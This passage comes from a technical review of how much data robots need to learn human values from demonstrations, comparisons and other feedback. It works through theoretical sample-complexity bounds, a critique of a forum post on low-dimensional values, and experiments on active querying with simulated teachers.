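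### Why practice needs far fewer

Even these smaller numbers are far above what experiments have needed. In Abbeel and Ng's grid test, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations at the same ε and δ, but the program came close to the expert after a few. For each of their driving styles, one two-minute drive was enough for a recognisable imitation.

The gap arises partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each feature, so it must allow for demonstrations that swing between extremes, while real demonstrators are usually more consistent. If their demonstrations vary a tenth as much as the worst case allows, about a hundredth as many will give the same accuracy. The formula also has to hold for weights that make every estimation error count, but in practice many errors cancel out or concern features the person hardly cares about. A small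 error in the averages also often leaves the best policy unchanged. The Bayesian test by Trinh and colleagues needs far fewer demonstrations partly because it checks the regret of one particular policy, given the demonstrations the robot saw.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the k in front. They treat learning as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make the robot look worst compared with the expert. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the total error can't exceed the largest error on any one feature. The number of demonstrations that suffices becomes

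m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most a third of ε, because the proof divides the tolerance between several sources of error. For 1,000 features and γ = 0.99, this gives 191 million demonstrations instead of 21 billion. For 10 features and γ = 0.9, it gives 1.08 million, hardly an improvement on 1.2 million, because the division by three uses up most of the gain. Allowing weights of either sign roughly doubles the number of features, but since they now appear only in the logarithm, this adds only about 12% to the smaller number and 7% to the larger.

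Syed and Schapire believe that the improved bound on the number of demonstrations also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that it does. If so, the improvement comes from a better proof, and the older algorithm never needed the extra demonstrations.

Syed and Schapire's method can outperform a careless expert. A robot that only matches the expert's features performs almost the same as the expert, even when the expert does badly. Syed and Schapire's robot can do better because it is also given which features are good and which are bad. Even without demonstrations, it can find the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

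Both guarantees depend on the robot having the right features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that Abbeel and Ng also implicitly assume that the robot knows the right scale for each feature. If a weight is really 10 in the robot's units instead of at most 1, the loss can be ten times the stated tolerance, and bringing it back down takes 100 times as many demonstrations. A missing feature can be worse. In Syed and Schapire's formula with γ = 0.9, if the best weighted sum of the available features misstates the reward by just 0.005 per step, this error uses up the whole tolerance of 0.1, and no number of demonstrations satisfies the theorem.

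### Recovering a value model

Matching an expert's behaviour is enough for the task at hand, but a robot that has to work elsewhere needs the value model. Most theoretical results on how much data it takes to learn that model count samples of the environment, which show where each action leads, rather than observations of a person. They usually assume that the learner already knows the expert's whole policy.

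*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes a method for finding one value model under which the expert's policy is exactly optimal. It assumes that rewards depend only on the current state, such as a robot's position. For each state and each action the expert rejects there, the learner calculates the value lost by taking that action once and then returning to the expert's policy. Under a valid value model, none of these losses is negative.

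A model that scores everything equally passes this check, so Komanduru and Honorio require each loss to be at least some margin β. They show that without a margin no finite amount of data is enough, since the slightest error in the learner's picture of the environment could make the expert's policy look wrong. With S states and A actions, the number of samples that suffices is of order

S² × log(SA) / β²

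The full formula also includes a term for how easily the learner can reach every state, which adds at least another factor of S. In simulations on small random environments, the method found a valid model in almost every trial once the number of samples passed the predicted level. Ng and Russell's original method did much worse on the same data.

In a second paper, *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved that some problems need on the order of S log S samples. They built a family of environments that look almost the same but require different value models. Telling S such environments apart takes about log₂ S bits, and each observed move provides only a small multiple of 1/S bits. With fewer samples than the bound, a learner using any method picks the wrong environment at least half the time. They also ran five existing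 methods on a seven-state example, and each succeeded in fewer than half of the trials with sample sizes near or below the bound.

The gap between S² log(SA) and S log S is larger than it looks, because the second applies to problems whose margin β shrinks as the number of states grows. For a fixed margin, the two orders differ by a factor of about S⁴. With the margin from the seven-state example, the full formulas give a lower bound of about 370 samples and an upper bound of at least 1.4 billion, so the true requirement could be almost anywhere between them.

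Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to choose one value model and instead estimate the set of all models that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. The estimate is good enough if every model in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most ε at every state, action and step, and the other way round. The learner may try any action in any state as often as it likes. For tasks of H steps, they proved that the hardest problems need a number of samples of order

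H³ × S × A × (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

If the environment behaves the same way at every step, the H³ factor in the bound becomes H². Sampling every state and action equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so a better sampling strategy can't help much in the worst case.

Upper and lower bounds of the same order can still be far apart. For a grid of 25 cells with four moves and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the full formulas give a lower bound of about 53,000 samples and an upper bound of about 11 billion. Trinh and colleagues' robot needed only five or six demonstrations in a grid of the same size because it already knew how the grid worked and needed only one good policy. The bounds apply to Metelli and colleagues' learner, which has to discover how the environment works and describe every possible explanation of the expert's behaviour, including rewards in places the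 expert never goes.

Metelli and colleagues also found that assuming a simpler value model can make the estimate less reliable. Suppose the expert always takes an action that leads to one room slightly more often than to another. If rewards depend only on the room, the first room must be worth at least as much as the second. But a tiny sampling error can make the second room look more likely in the learner's data, and the learner would then infer that the second room is worth at least as much as the first. The estimated set can be off by 1 on a scale from −1 to 1, however small the error in the odds.

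### Learning from weaker experts as well

Demonstrations from less skilled people can narrow the set of possible value models, which is often large. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that can watch its test drivers as well as its professionals. The learner has to know a limit on how much worse each test driver is. If a test driver brakes early at a corner where the professional never does, and is known to be only slightly worse overall, then braking early there can't be very bad. From the professional's driving alone, the learner could infer only that braking early is no better than what the professional does.

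Observing a weaker expert as well as the best one helps when the weaker expert behaves differently but performs nearly as well. It adds no information about the values being learned if the weaker expert copies the best one or might be arbitrarily bad.

This narrower set is less ambiguous, but estimating it takes at least as many samples as estimating the set for a single expert, and sometimes more. Each sample now includes an action from every expert, and when weaker experts act partly at random, the learner has to watch them long enough to see their rare actions. Poiani and colleagues proved a second lower bound, on the number of actions the learner must see from each weaker expert. This bound rises as the rare actions become less frequent.

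| Result | What the learner finds | What it samples | What it knows already | Order of the number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Policy close to the expert's | Demonstrations | Features, environment | k log(k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² is enough |
| Syed and Schapire | Policy as good as the expert's or better | Demonstrations | Features and their signs, environment | log(k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² is enough |
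| Komanduru and Honorio, upper bound | One valid value model | Moves in the environment | Expert's policy | S² log(SA) / β² is enough |
| Komanduru and Honorio, lower bound | One valid value model | Moves in the environment | Expert's policy | S log S is necessary |
| Metelli and colleagues | All valid value models | Moves from any chosen state | Expert's policy | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) / ε² is necessary, and nearly enough |
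| Poiani and colleagues | All value models that fit several experts | Moves, and every expert's actions | Limit on each weaker expert's loss | At least as many as for one expert |

### Comparisons, and why a good estimate can give a bad policy

For comparisons, the theory does count people's answers. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a learner that receives a finished set of comparisons and can't ask for more. They assume that values are a weighted sum of k features the learner already knows, and that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's error after n comparisons is at most

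C × √((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. At the same C and δ = 0.05, a model with 4,000 features needs about 570 times as many comparisons as one with four.

The error in this formula is the model's typical mistake about the difference in value between two options, averaged over the pairs in the data. Options that rarely appear in the data hardly affect this average, but a robot looking for the best option may still choose one of them. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases in which a policy trained on the estimate loses at least 0.1 on average.

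An invented example shows how this can happen. The three mug-carrying paths, A, B and C, are again worth 6.1, 5.1 and 4.1 to the owner, and the robot learns a separate value for each. It has a million answers comparing A with B, but only one comparing A with C. The owner has a 12% chance of picking C in that comparison. If she does, the most probable explanation of the data is that C is far better than A, so the robot takes C and loses 2.0. The average loss is therefore about 0.24, and another million comparisons of A with B would not reduce it. The measured error is still tiny, because only about one comparison in a million involves C.

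The remedy is a pessimistic rule, in which the robot estimates a range of plausible values for each option and chooses the option whose lowest plausible value is highest. C has a very wide range after a single comparison, so the robot chooses A. Zhu and colleagues showed that under this rule the policy's loss shrinks at the same rate as the error, in proportion to √((k + log(1/δ)) / n), and that this rate is close to the best possible.

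Pessimism works only if the data cover the options a good policy would choose. If A were the path with only one comparison, a pessimistic robot would probably reject it even though it is the best. So the number of comparisons is not enough to judge a dataset, because a thousand comparisons that include the best options can be more useful than a million that leave them out.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty during the training of language models can serve as a form of pessimism. They cite InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human rankings, as an example. Their proofs apply only roughly to such models because they assume fixed features, while real training usually changes the features as well as the weights.

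They also found that a common way of using rankings wastes some information. When a person ranks four answers, InstructGPT's method splits the ranking into six pairs and treats each as a separate comparison. This still reaches the right weights with enough data, but fitting the whole ranking at once gives a less noisy estimate when there is plenty of data, so it needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy.

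### Do values have to be low-dimensional?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Abbeel and Ng's bound to argue that people's values must be fairly simple for machines to learn them. With 1,000 features and a long horizon, the bound is over 20 billion demonstrations, more than anyone could collect. With 10 features, it falls by a factor of 177. The post proposes that human values are learnable because evolution squeezed motivation through a small number of channels. On this view, people's inconsistencies are a good sign because they come from the detail lost in that compression.

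The post is labelled "Confident in the direction, not confident in the numbers," and the numbers are indeed weak support. The post treats 20 billion as the number a learner needs, but the bound shows only that 20 billion is enough. It also calls ε = 0.1 a 10% tolerance, although at that horizon it is 0.1% of the largest possible reward. With a true 10% tolerance, Syed and Schapire's formula gives about 10,800 demonstrations for 10 features and 19,100 for 1,000 features, less than twice as many.

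Dimension still matters. If someone has a thousand small concerns with equal weights, all the realistic options may differ by much less than 10% of the maximum, and telling them apart would take a smaller ε. For comparisons, Zhu and colleagues' results more clearly support the direction of the post's claim, because the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k once k is large.

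The post also suggests a test. If values have about 10 dimensions, a model that predicts people's choices should improve quickly at first and then level off after around 150 comparisons. The post derives this from a range between k log k and k², where k is the number of dimensions. For k = 10, that range is 23 to 100, so the figure of 150 depends on a constant that the post doesn't give. Noise in people's answers would also change when the model levels off.

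One commenter offers further evidence that values are low-dimensional. Training a language model to write insecure code may also make it start giving harmful medical advice, and researchers can often control this change through one or a few directions in the model's internal activity. The commenter infers that the model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

Another commenter replies that a single direction can point to a complicated concept without containing it. A language model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works because the rest of the model already encodes information about elephants. A direction for goodness likewise depends on everything the model has learned about what people consider good.

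The k in Abbeel and Ng's formula counts the weights left to learn once the learner has the right features. It doesn't count the information needed to build those features. A model that already has a detailed concept of kindness might need only a few answers from someone to learn how much they value it. A model without the concept would also have to learn the concept itself, though not necessarily from that person's choices.

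The first commenter accepts much of this but argues that the full description still can't be enormous. A model with eight billion parameters fits in about eight gigabytes, and what it has learned about goodness has to share that space with everything else it has learned. But eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, and a comparison carries at most one bit, so values could fit within this limit and still be far too complicated to learn from comparisons alone.

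A commenter also objected to the post's evolutionary explanation, arguing that a simple reward system in the brain does not imply simple values, because people's values also depend on their experiences, and a lifetime of experience contains a great deal of information. The commenter doubts that evolution's bottleneck is needed to explain whatever simplicity values have, since any effective learning system, including the brain, already favours simple solutions.

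## Simulated teachers and the choice of questions

Worst-case bounds rarely predict how many questions a method needs in practice, so researchers run experiments. In most of these, a simulated teacher (a program with known values) answers the questions instead of a person.

### Teachers with known values

Researchers can measure error exactly with a simulated teacher because they chose its values, so they can calculate the regret of any action and the right answer to any comparison. When a model's prediction differs from a real person's answer, the error may be in the model or the person may have slipped. A simulated teacher can also answer one method's questions and then another's without getting tired or remembering the first set.

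The simplest simulated teacher always picks the option it values more. Most studies add random mistakes using the Bradley-Terry formula. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, argues that testing only with a perfect teacher is unrealistic, and includes teachers with several other flaws. A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip. If the weight falls by 10% with each step back from the end, a moment ten steps earlier counts about a third as much as the last one. Another teacher skips a question when both clips are too poor, and a third gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability.

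### How a learner picks its next question

Random questions waste many answers. Active querying means choosing each question for how much its answer is expected to teach, and usually works like this:

1. The robot draws a sample of weights that are plausible given the answers so far.
2. For a candidate question, it calculates how likely each answer would be under each set of weights.
3. It turns these probabilities into a score for the question.
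4. It scores many other candidates in the same way and asks the one with the highest score.
5. It updates its probabilities with the answer and starts again.

The usual score is mutual information, the number of bits that the answer is expected to provide about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

mutual information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the weights)

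H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If one of two answers has probability p, then

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H equals 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The average is the person's uncertainty when she answers, so a good question is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer.

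The coffee-carrying robot from earlier considers two kinds of owner equally likely. One mostly wants the cup upright, and the other mostly wants it low. The table gives scores for four invented questions, with β = 1.

| Question | Upright-minded owner picks the first | Low-minded owner picks the first | Robot's uncertainty | Owner's uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright but high, or low but tilted? | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
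| Path A or path B? | 73% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Two identical paths | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Path A, or a far worse path? | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

After either answer to the top question, the robot is 95% sure which kind of owner it has. It learns nothing from asking about the identical paths, because both kinds of owner would choose at random. The robot is about equally unsure of the answers to the first three questions, so a learner that chose questions only by how unpredictable their answers were could not tell the best of them from the useless one.

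Bıyık and colleagues showed that a popular older score, called volume removal, has this fault. It favours questions whose answers should rule out the most weights, but they proved that a question showing the same path twice gets the highest possible score. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually stops at another question first. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. For example, a robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely would ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. In simulations, mutual information produced easier questions and faster learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also found faster learning with mutual information, and fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

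The procedure looks only one question ahead, since finding the best whole sequence usually takes too much computation. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, with a fixed list of possible questions and exact calculations, the procedure gains at least 90% of the information the best sequence would give if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions.

They also give a rule for stopping. The robot subtracts a penalty for the person's time or effort from each question's mutual information, and it stops when no question's information exceeds its penalty. If the penalty were 0.3 bits for every question in the table, the robot would ask the top one but not whether the owner prefers A or B. Researchers also use active querying to learn moral preferences and to choose comparisons for training language models.

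### Three ways of choosing, with 30 simulated users

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested active querying for robots that physically assist people, such as exoskeletons. A user cares about outcomes like how tiring it is to walk, but the robot can only change its control settings, so it has to learn both how the settings affect this particular user and how much the user values the results. For each query, the user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one, which Park and Collins assume takes two minutes.

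Each of the 30 simulated users was created from random smooth functions. One set of functions linked eight control settings to eight outcomes, and another function gave the outcomes a value between 0 and 1. The users made mistakes mostly when two options were close in value. They picked the worse option 24% of the time when the values differed by 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08. The robot's movements and measurements were also slightly noisy.

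The robot chose its next setting in one of three ways. Random querying picked a setting at random. Mutual-information querying predicted the outcome of each candidate setting and picked the one whose comparison with the previous setting should be most informative. But the robot's predictions are often poor, so the user may not experience the informative comparison it planned.

Park and Collins designed a third rule, Boundary Lookahead, to deal with this. The robot first collects 32 settings for which it is especially unsure whether the user would prefer them to the previous setting, favoring those whose effects it could still learn more about. It then estimates how trying each candidate would improve its knowledge of the user's body and values, and picks the candidate expected to remove the most uncertainty, averaged over the 32 settings.

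Park and Collins measured the robot's accuracy on pairs of outcomes it had not trained on, divided evenly among four ranges of difference in value. They compared its predictions with the users' true values and counted the queries needed for the average preference error to fall to 10%.

| Way of choosing | Queries to 10% error | Time at two minutes per query |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
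| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

The boundary method has a data-efficiency gain of 2.3 over random querying and 1.4 over mutual information. Running all three methods on 30 real people for up to 1,000 queries each would have taken about 3,000 hours, which helps explain why researchers start with simulations.

### Why 413 and 50 are both correct

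When Park and Collins tested the boundary method only on pairs whose values differed by at least 0.08, it reached 10% error after about 50 queries, one-eighth as many as before. The users, the learning method and the threshold did not change, so the reduction came from the choice of test pairs alone.

In the balanced test, half the pairs differ by less than 0.08. Even a model that ranks every other pair correctly must cut its error on these close pairs to 20% to reach 10% overall. Most of the additional 360 or so queries therefore go towards ranking options that the user values almost equally. If the model picks the worse of two such options, the user loses less than 8% of the scale. For a device that only has to be comfortable, 50 queries may be the more useful figure, but a researcher who wants to know exactly what the user values would need closer to 413.

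A query count is therefore hard to interpret without the value gaps in the test. Two papers could report 50 and 413 queries for equally good methods, and a reader who saw only those totals would wrongly conclude that one method was about eight times as efficient as the other.

In the results for individual users, some runs had not reached 10% error after 1,000 queries. Park and Collins fitted a logarithmic curve to each of these runs and extended it until it crossed the threshold. The fitted curve must eventually cross, even if the real error would have levelled off above 10%. For the closest pairs, with gaps between 0.02 and 0.04, they considered the crossing point too unreliable to report.

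### When choosing questions helps less, or does harm

Choosing queries by mutual information lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew. At the highest number Park and Collins tested, it needed more queries than random choice. They suggest that with many outcomes, large parts of the space lie far from any observation, and plausible value models diverge there mainly because they extrapolate differently. Questions about these regions provide many bits of information but may hardly improve predictions elsewhere. Mutual information also did worse than random choice on the pairs with the largest value gaps. The boundary method kept its advantage in both cases.

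More noise increased the number of queries every method needed, but it also increased the relative benefit of active querying. A random learner keeps asking questions with unreliable answers, whereas a learner that uses mutual information gives those questions a low score.

Good questions cannot make up for a value model that is too simple. When Park and Collins used a weighted sum of the outcomes as the value model, its error levelled off above 10%, even when the boundary method chose the questions. Their more flexible model, a Gaussian process, kept improving. They gave the simulated users values that a weighted sum could not represent, so this result does not show that real people's values are equally complicated.

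The Gaussian process might have done well because its assumptions about smoothness matched the functions that defined the users. To check this, Park and Collins created users from three other kinds of function. After 1,000 queries, preference error for these users ranged from 6.4% to 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for the original ones. The kind of user with the lowest preference error also had the largest average regret in the final setting, 0.086, but the differences in regret were small compared with their uncertainty.

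When Park and Collins hid outcomes that the users cared about, preference error rose sharply, but adding irrelevant outcomes raised it only modestly. The robot can learn from further queries that an extra outcome doesn't matter, but not how much the user values an outcome that its model leaves out. They therefore recommend keeping any outcome that users might reasonably care about, without adding every available measurement.

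A poor prior also wastes questions, because the robot uses it to calculate mutual information. Merker and colleagues found the largest effect in a simulated kitchen, after a teacher had neglected two features in the demonstrations, the robot's distance from a person and whether it pointed a utensil at them. After four queries, the robot with the corrected prior scored 30.8% higher than the standard one. They also tried keeping the uncorrected prior and choosing questions specifically about the neglected features, but the robot learned more slowly this way than with the corrected prior.

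Finally, learning faster does not always lead to a better choice of action. After 1,000 queries, Park and Collins found that the boundary and mutual-information methods did about equally well when the robot could choose from the full range of settings. They also tried 210 restrictions on four of the eight settings, like those a different device or a safety rule might impose, and the boundary method did best.

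### Active querying with neural networks

Calculating mutual information requires a sample of plausible value models. Drawing one is fairly easy when a model has a few weights, but a neural network has thousands. A common solution is to train an ensemble of several networks and use them as the sample, which takes a lot of computing. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead allow the network to vary in only 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks the uncertainty in these directions with an extended Kalman filter, a standard technique for updating an estimate after each noisy measurement. It can then draw 100 plausible networks without training each one.

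Zhou and Biyik compared it with four other methods on 12 tasks, including simulated walking, maze navigation and a robotic hand twirling a pen. They repeated each task with 12 random seeds. A simulated teacher gave eight starting answers and then answered 60 queries that each method chose from a pool of 150,000 pairs of short clips. The teacher made mistakes on about 5–15% of the pairs. Zhou and Biyik measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answers on 3,000 test pairs, and averaged this over the learning curve on a logarithmic scale.

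Choosing questions by mutual information instead of at random improved the score of a five-network ensemble by 0.12. PreferenceEKF improved by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Two other methods improved by 0.03 and 0.04, and one got slightly worse. When both used mutual information, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. PreferenceEKF with random questions would therefore have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen questions, so a better way of representing uncertainty helped more than better questions did.

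Two other rules worked no better than random questions for PreferenceEKF: choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer, and choosing the question on which the sampled networks disagreed most. The example of the identical paths would suggest this result for the first rule, since that rule doesn't account for the teacher's own uncertainty.

These results seem to conflict with Park and Collins' main test, where mutual information had a gain of 1.7 over random querying. But Zhou and Biyik stopped after 60 queries and did not balance their test pairs by value gap. If many of the pairs had an obvious winner, active querying could not have helped much, since Park and Collins found its largest benefit on close pairs. The two studies also used different value models and accuracy measures, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

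Zhou and Biyik then used the learned value models to train robots. The robots performed about equally well whichever method had produced the model, despite the clear differences in prediction scores.

### Choosing questions in batches

A robot that asks one question at a time has to wait for each answer before asking the next. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot collect many pairs of attempts at a task and then select a batch to show to the teacher. Several people could answer a batch at the same time.

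They select questions by D-optimal design, a method from statistics. For each question, the robot lists the differences between the two attempts on every feature, and calls this list x. It then combines the questions into a matrix

V = λI + sum of x xᵀ over the questions

and repeatedly adds the question that increases the determinant of V the most. The starting term λI is a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features, uprightness and distance from the laptop, and λ is 1, so the determinant starts at 1. A question whose paths differ by 1 in uprightness alone raises it to 2. A second question of the same kind would raise it only to 3, but one about distance from the laptop would raise it to 4. The method therefore favours features that earlier questions haven't covered. Identical paths have no differences and add nothing. Unlike mutual information, the determinant does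 not depend on how predictable the answer is, so the method may select a question with an obvious answer.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues proved that the robot's total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √(κd³T), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and κ is large when value differences can be big enough to make some answers almost certain. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. But they also cite a proof that, in the worst case, any method with total regret of order √T needs a number of queries proportional to T, so choosing queries carefully can reduce their number only by a constant factor on the hardest tasks.

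Their experiment used an easier task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The teacher's preferences were based on the true rewards, and each method had ten runs of 30 rounds, with at most 150 queries per run. The version with D-optimal design performed best and needed considerably fewer queries than the versions without it. A robot trained directly on the true rewards did about as well but used 4.9 million reward readings.

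Comparing 150 answers with 4.9 million readings greatly overstates the saving. The readings come from a program and take almost no effort to produce, and the robots that learned from preferences also practised extensively between questions, using rewards from their learned value models. Comparing the design with a random selection of the same number of questions would be more useful, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared it only with versions that asked about all the pairs. Their result agrees with Park and Collins' finding that selection can reduce the number of queries, but it doesn't show how much of the saving came from choosing good questions and how much from the task needing few answers.

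### Where simulated teachers differ from people

The teacher in these experiments usually follows the choice model that the learner assumes. Zhou and Biyik generated answers from the Bradley-Terry model, and every method they tested used the same model to learn from those answers. Park and Collins used a slightly different formula for their users' mistakes, but they gave the robot the true noise level for choosing questions, which nobody would know for a new user. When the learner's assumptions are correct, its estimate of how much it will learn from an answer is also roughly correct. A real person might find a supposedly informative question confusing, which this kind of simulation cannot reveal. The flawed teachers in *B-Pref* make the test harder, but researchers still have to think of each flaw and decide how large to make it.

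Simulated teachers and people can also give different results. Merker and colleagues tested an explanation that told the teacher which neglected feature to focus on. In simulation, adding the explanation to the standard method made its performance level off at a lower value. In a study with 12 people, explanations significantly improved the learned values after ten queries. The simulated teacher already considered every feature in each answer, so narrowing its attention probably only removed information. People find it hard to keep several features in mind, which is probably why the explanations helped them.

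Zhou and Biyik also tested their methods on answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active querying than with random questions. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for one person cannot represent. If so, the test is weak evidence about active querying with a single real user.

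Park and Collins had not yet tested their method on people. They point out that a real user's true values usually can't be observed, so it would be hard to tell whether an error came from the learning method, a missing outcome or the user's own inconsistency. Their simulated users kept the same values for all 1,000 queries, while a real person might get tired or change their mind well before the 413th query.

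## Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings compared

A robot can choose what kind of observation to ask for, as well as which question to ask. Which kind teaches it most depends on whether researchers count observations or minutes. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that a demonstration shows the robot an action at every step, while a comparison gives it only one choice between whole paths. Demonstrations therefore tend to look better per observation. But people often demonstrate badly, because a robot with many joints is hard to steer. A demonstration also usually takes longer than a comparison, so comparisons can look better per minute.

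### Every observation as a choice

Jeon and colleagues made different kinds of observation comparable by treating each one as a choice from a set of options. They call this reward-rational choice. For each kind of observation, the researcher specifies which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Observation | The person's options | What the chosen option stands for |
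|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths shown | The path she picks |
| Demonstration | Every path she could have taken | The path she takes |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent to follow the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stopping there for good, or finishing the planned path |
| Thumbs up or down | Up, or down | The robot's path, or the path she expected |
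| Spoken instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any path that obeys the instruction |

The probability of choosing each option then follows the same noisily rational formula as for a demonstration. The formula uses the value of the path the option stands for, or the average value if the option stands for several paths.

This lets the robot learn from signals that have no obvious score. If the owner presses the off switch as the mug approaches her laptop, the robot can infer that she would rather it stopped there than finished its path. The robot can also interpret an instruction by considering what else the person could have said. Staying still would satisfy "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that would probably have told the robot to stay still.

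The formula gives probabilities for the same weights with every kind of observation, so the robot can learn from a mixture of kinds by multiplying the probabilities. It can also calculate the mutual information of each kind and ask for the most informative one. Jeon and colleagues note that this calculation can easily account for what each kind requires, such as human time.

A choice from n options carries at most log₂(n) bits, which is one bit for a comparison between two options and about ten for a demonstration chosen from 1,000 possible paths. In a small grid example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot had to learn a person's preferences about walking on a rug, getting it dirty and reaching a goal. One comparison showed that the person disliked walking on the rug but gave no evidence about the goal, because both paths reached it. A single demonstration gave evidence about all three preferences.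 But with a demonstration, the robot has to guess which paths the person considered, while in a comparison it knows both options.

If a user can choose how to give feedback, that choice is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call it a meta-choice. For example, an owner who switches the robot off when she could have nudged it probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

### Ten rounds of questions

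Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons in eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells. The value of a cell was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in its colour, so the robot had three weights to learn. It could ask questions in four of the worlds, each with ten pairs of start and goal positions, and was tested in the other four. One version of the robot asked only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and a third chose between them in each round. Each version had ten rounds, and the results are averages over 50 sets of true weights.

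The simulated teacher never made mistakes, so each answer ruled out every set of weights that disagreed with it. The experiment used four measures of what was left:

- the volume, or how many sets of weights were still possible;
- the diameter, or the distance between the two most different sets;
- the maximum regret in the test worlds from acting on any of the remaining sets;
- the average regret in the test worlds over the remaining sets.

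The robot learned a lot from demonstrations in the first few rounds and then very little. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the weights down further. When the robot could use both, it ended with lower values on all four measures than with demonstrations alone, and it reached them in fewer rounds than with comparisons alone.

Demonstrations probably stopped helping because many sets of weights share the same best path. Once the robot has seen the best path between two points, seeing it again adds no information. A comparison can involve two paths that nobody would choose to demonstrate, and the answer may distinguish between sets of weights that share a best path.

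The combined robot benefited mostly from starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons, an order that other researchers had already chosen by hand. However, the experiment counted each demonstration or comparison as one round, regardless of how much effort it would take a person. It also assumed perfect answers, which favours demonstrations because a perfect demonstrator always picks the best of all possible paths.

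### When comparisons teach more

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that the best kind of observation depends on how reliably the person chooses (β). In their simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were the most informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low. This was true even when β was the same for both kinds of observation.

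They built a small model to explain this, illustrated here with an invented example. A robot is setting up a room for its owner. She cares strongly about one of N things, such as temperature or brightness, but the robot doesn't know which one or whether she wants more or less of it. Each thing has two bold settings, such as very warm and very cool, and ten mild ones, five in each direction. For the thing she cares about, a bold setting is worth 2 to her if it goes the way she wants and −2 if it doesn't, and a mild one is worth 1 or −1. Any setting of the other things is worth 0.5.

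In a demonstration, she picks any setting of any of the N things. In a comparison, the robot picks one of the N things and asks which of its two bold settings she prefers. The table shows how many bits the robot gains on average.

| β | Things she might care about (N) | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
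| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

When β is 0.5, the owner chooses unreliably. With two things she could care about, there are 24 settings, and she demonstrates her favourite only 9% of the time. Most of her other choices are mild or irrelevant settings, from which the robot learns little. A comparison excludes those settings, and if it is about the thing she cares about, she picks the right bold setting 88% of the time.

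When β is 2, she demonstrates her favourite 44% of the time, and that choice is evidence of both what she cares about and which direction she prefers. A comparison can show only the direction, and only if the robot asks about the right thing. The chance of that is one in N, so such a comparison gives at most 1/N bits on average. When N = 1, the robot always asks about the right thing, and comparisons are more informative than demonstrations at any value of β.

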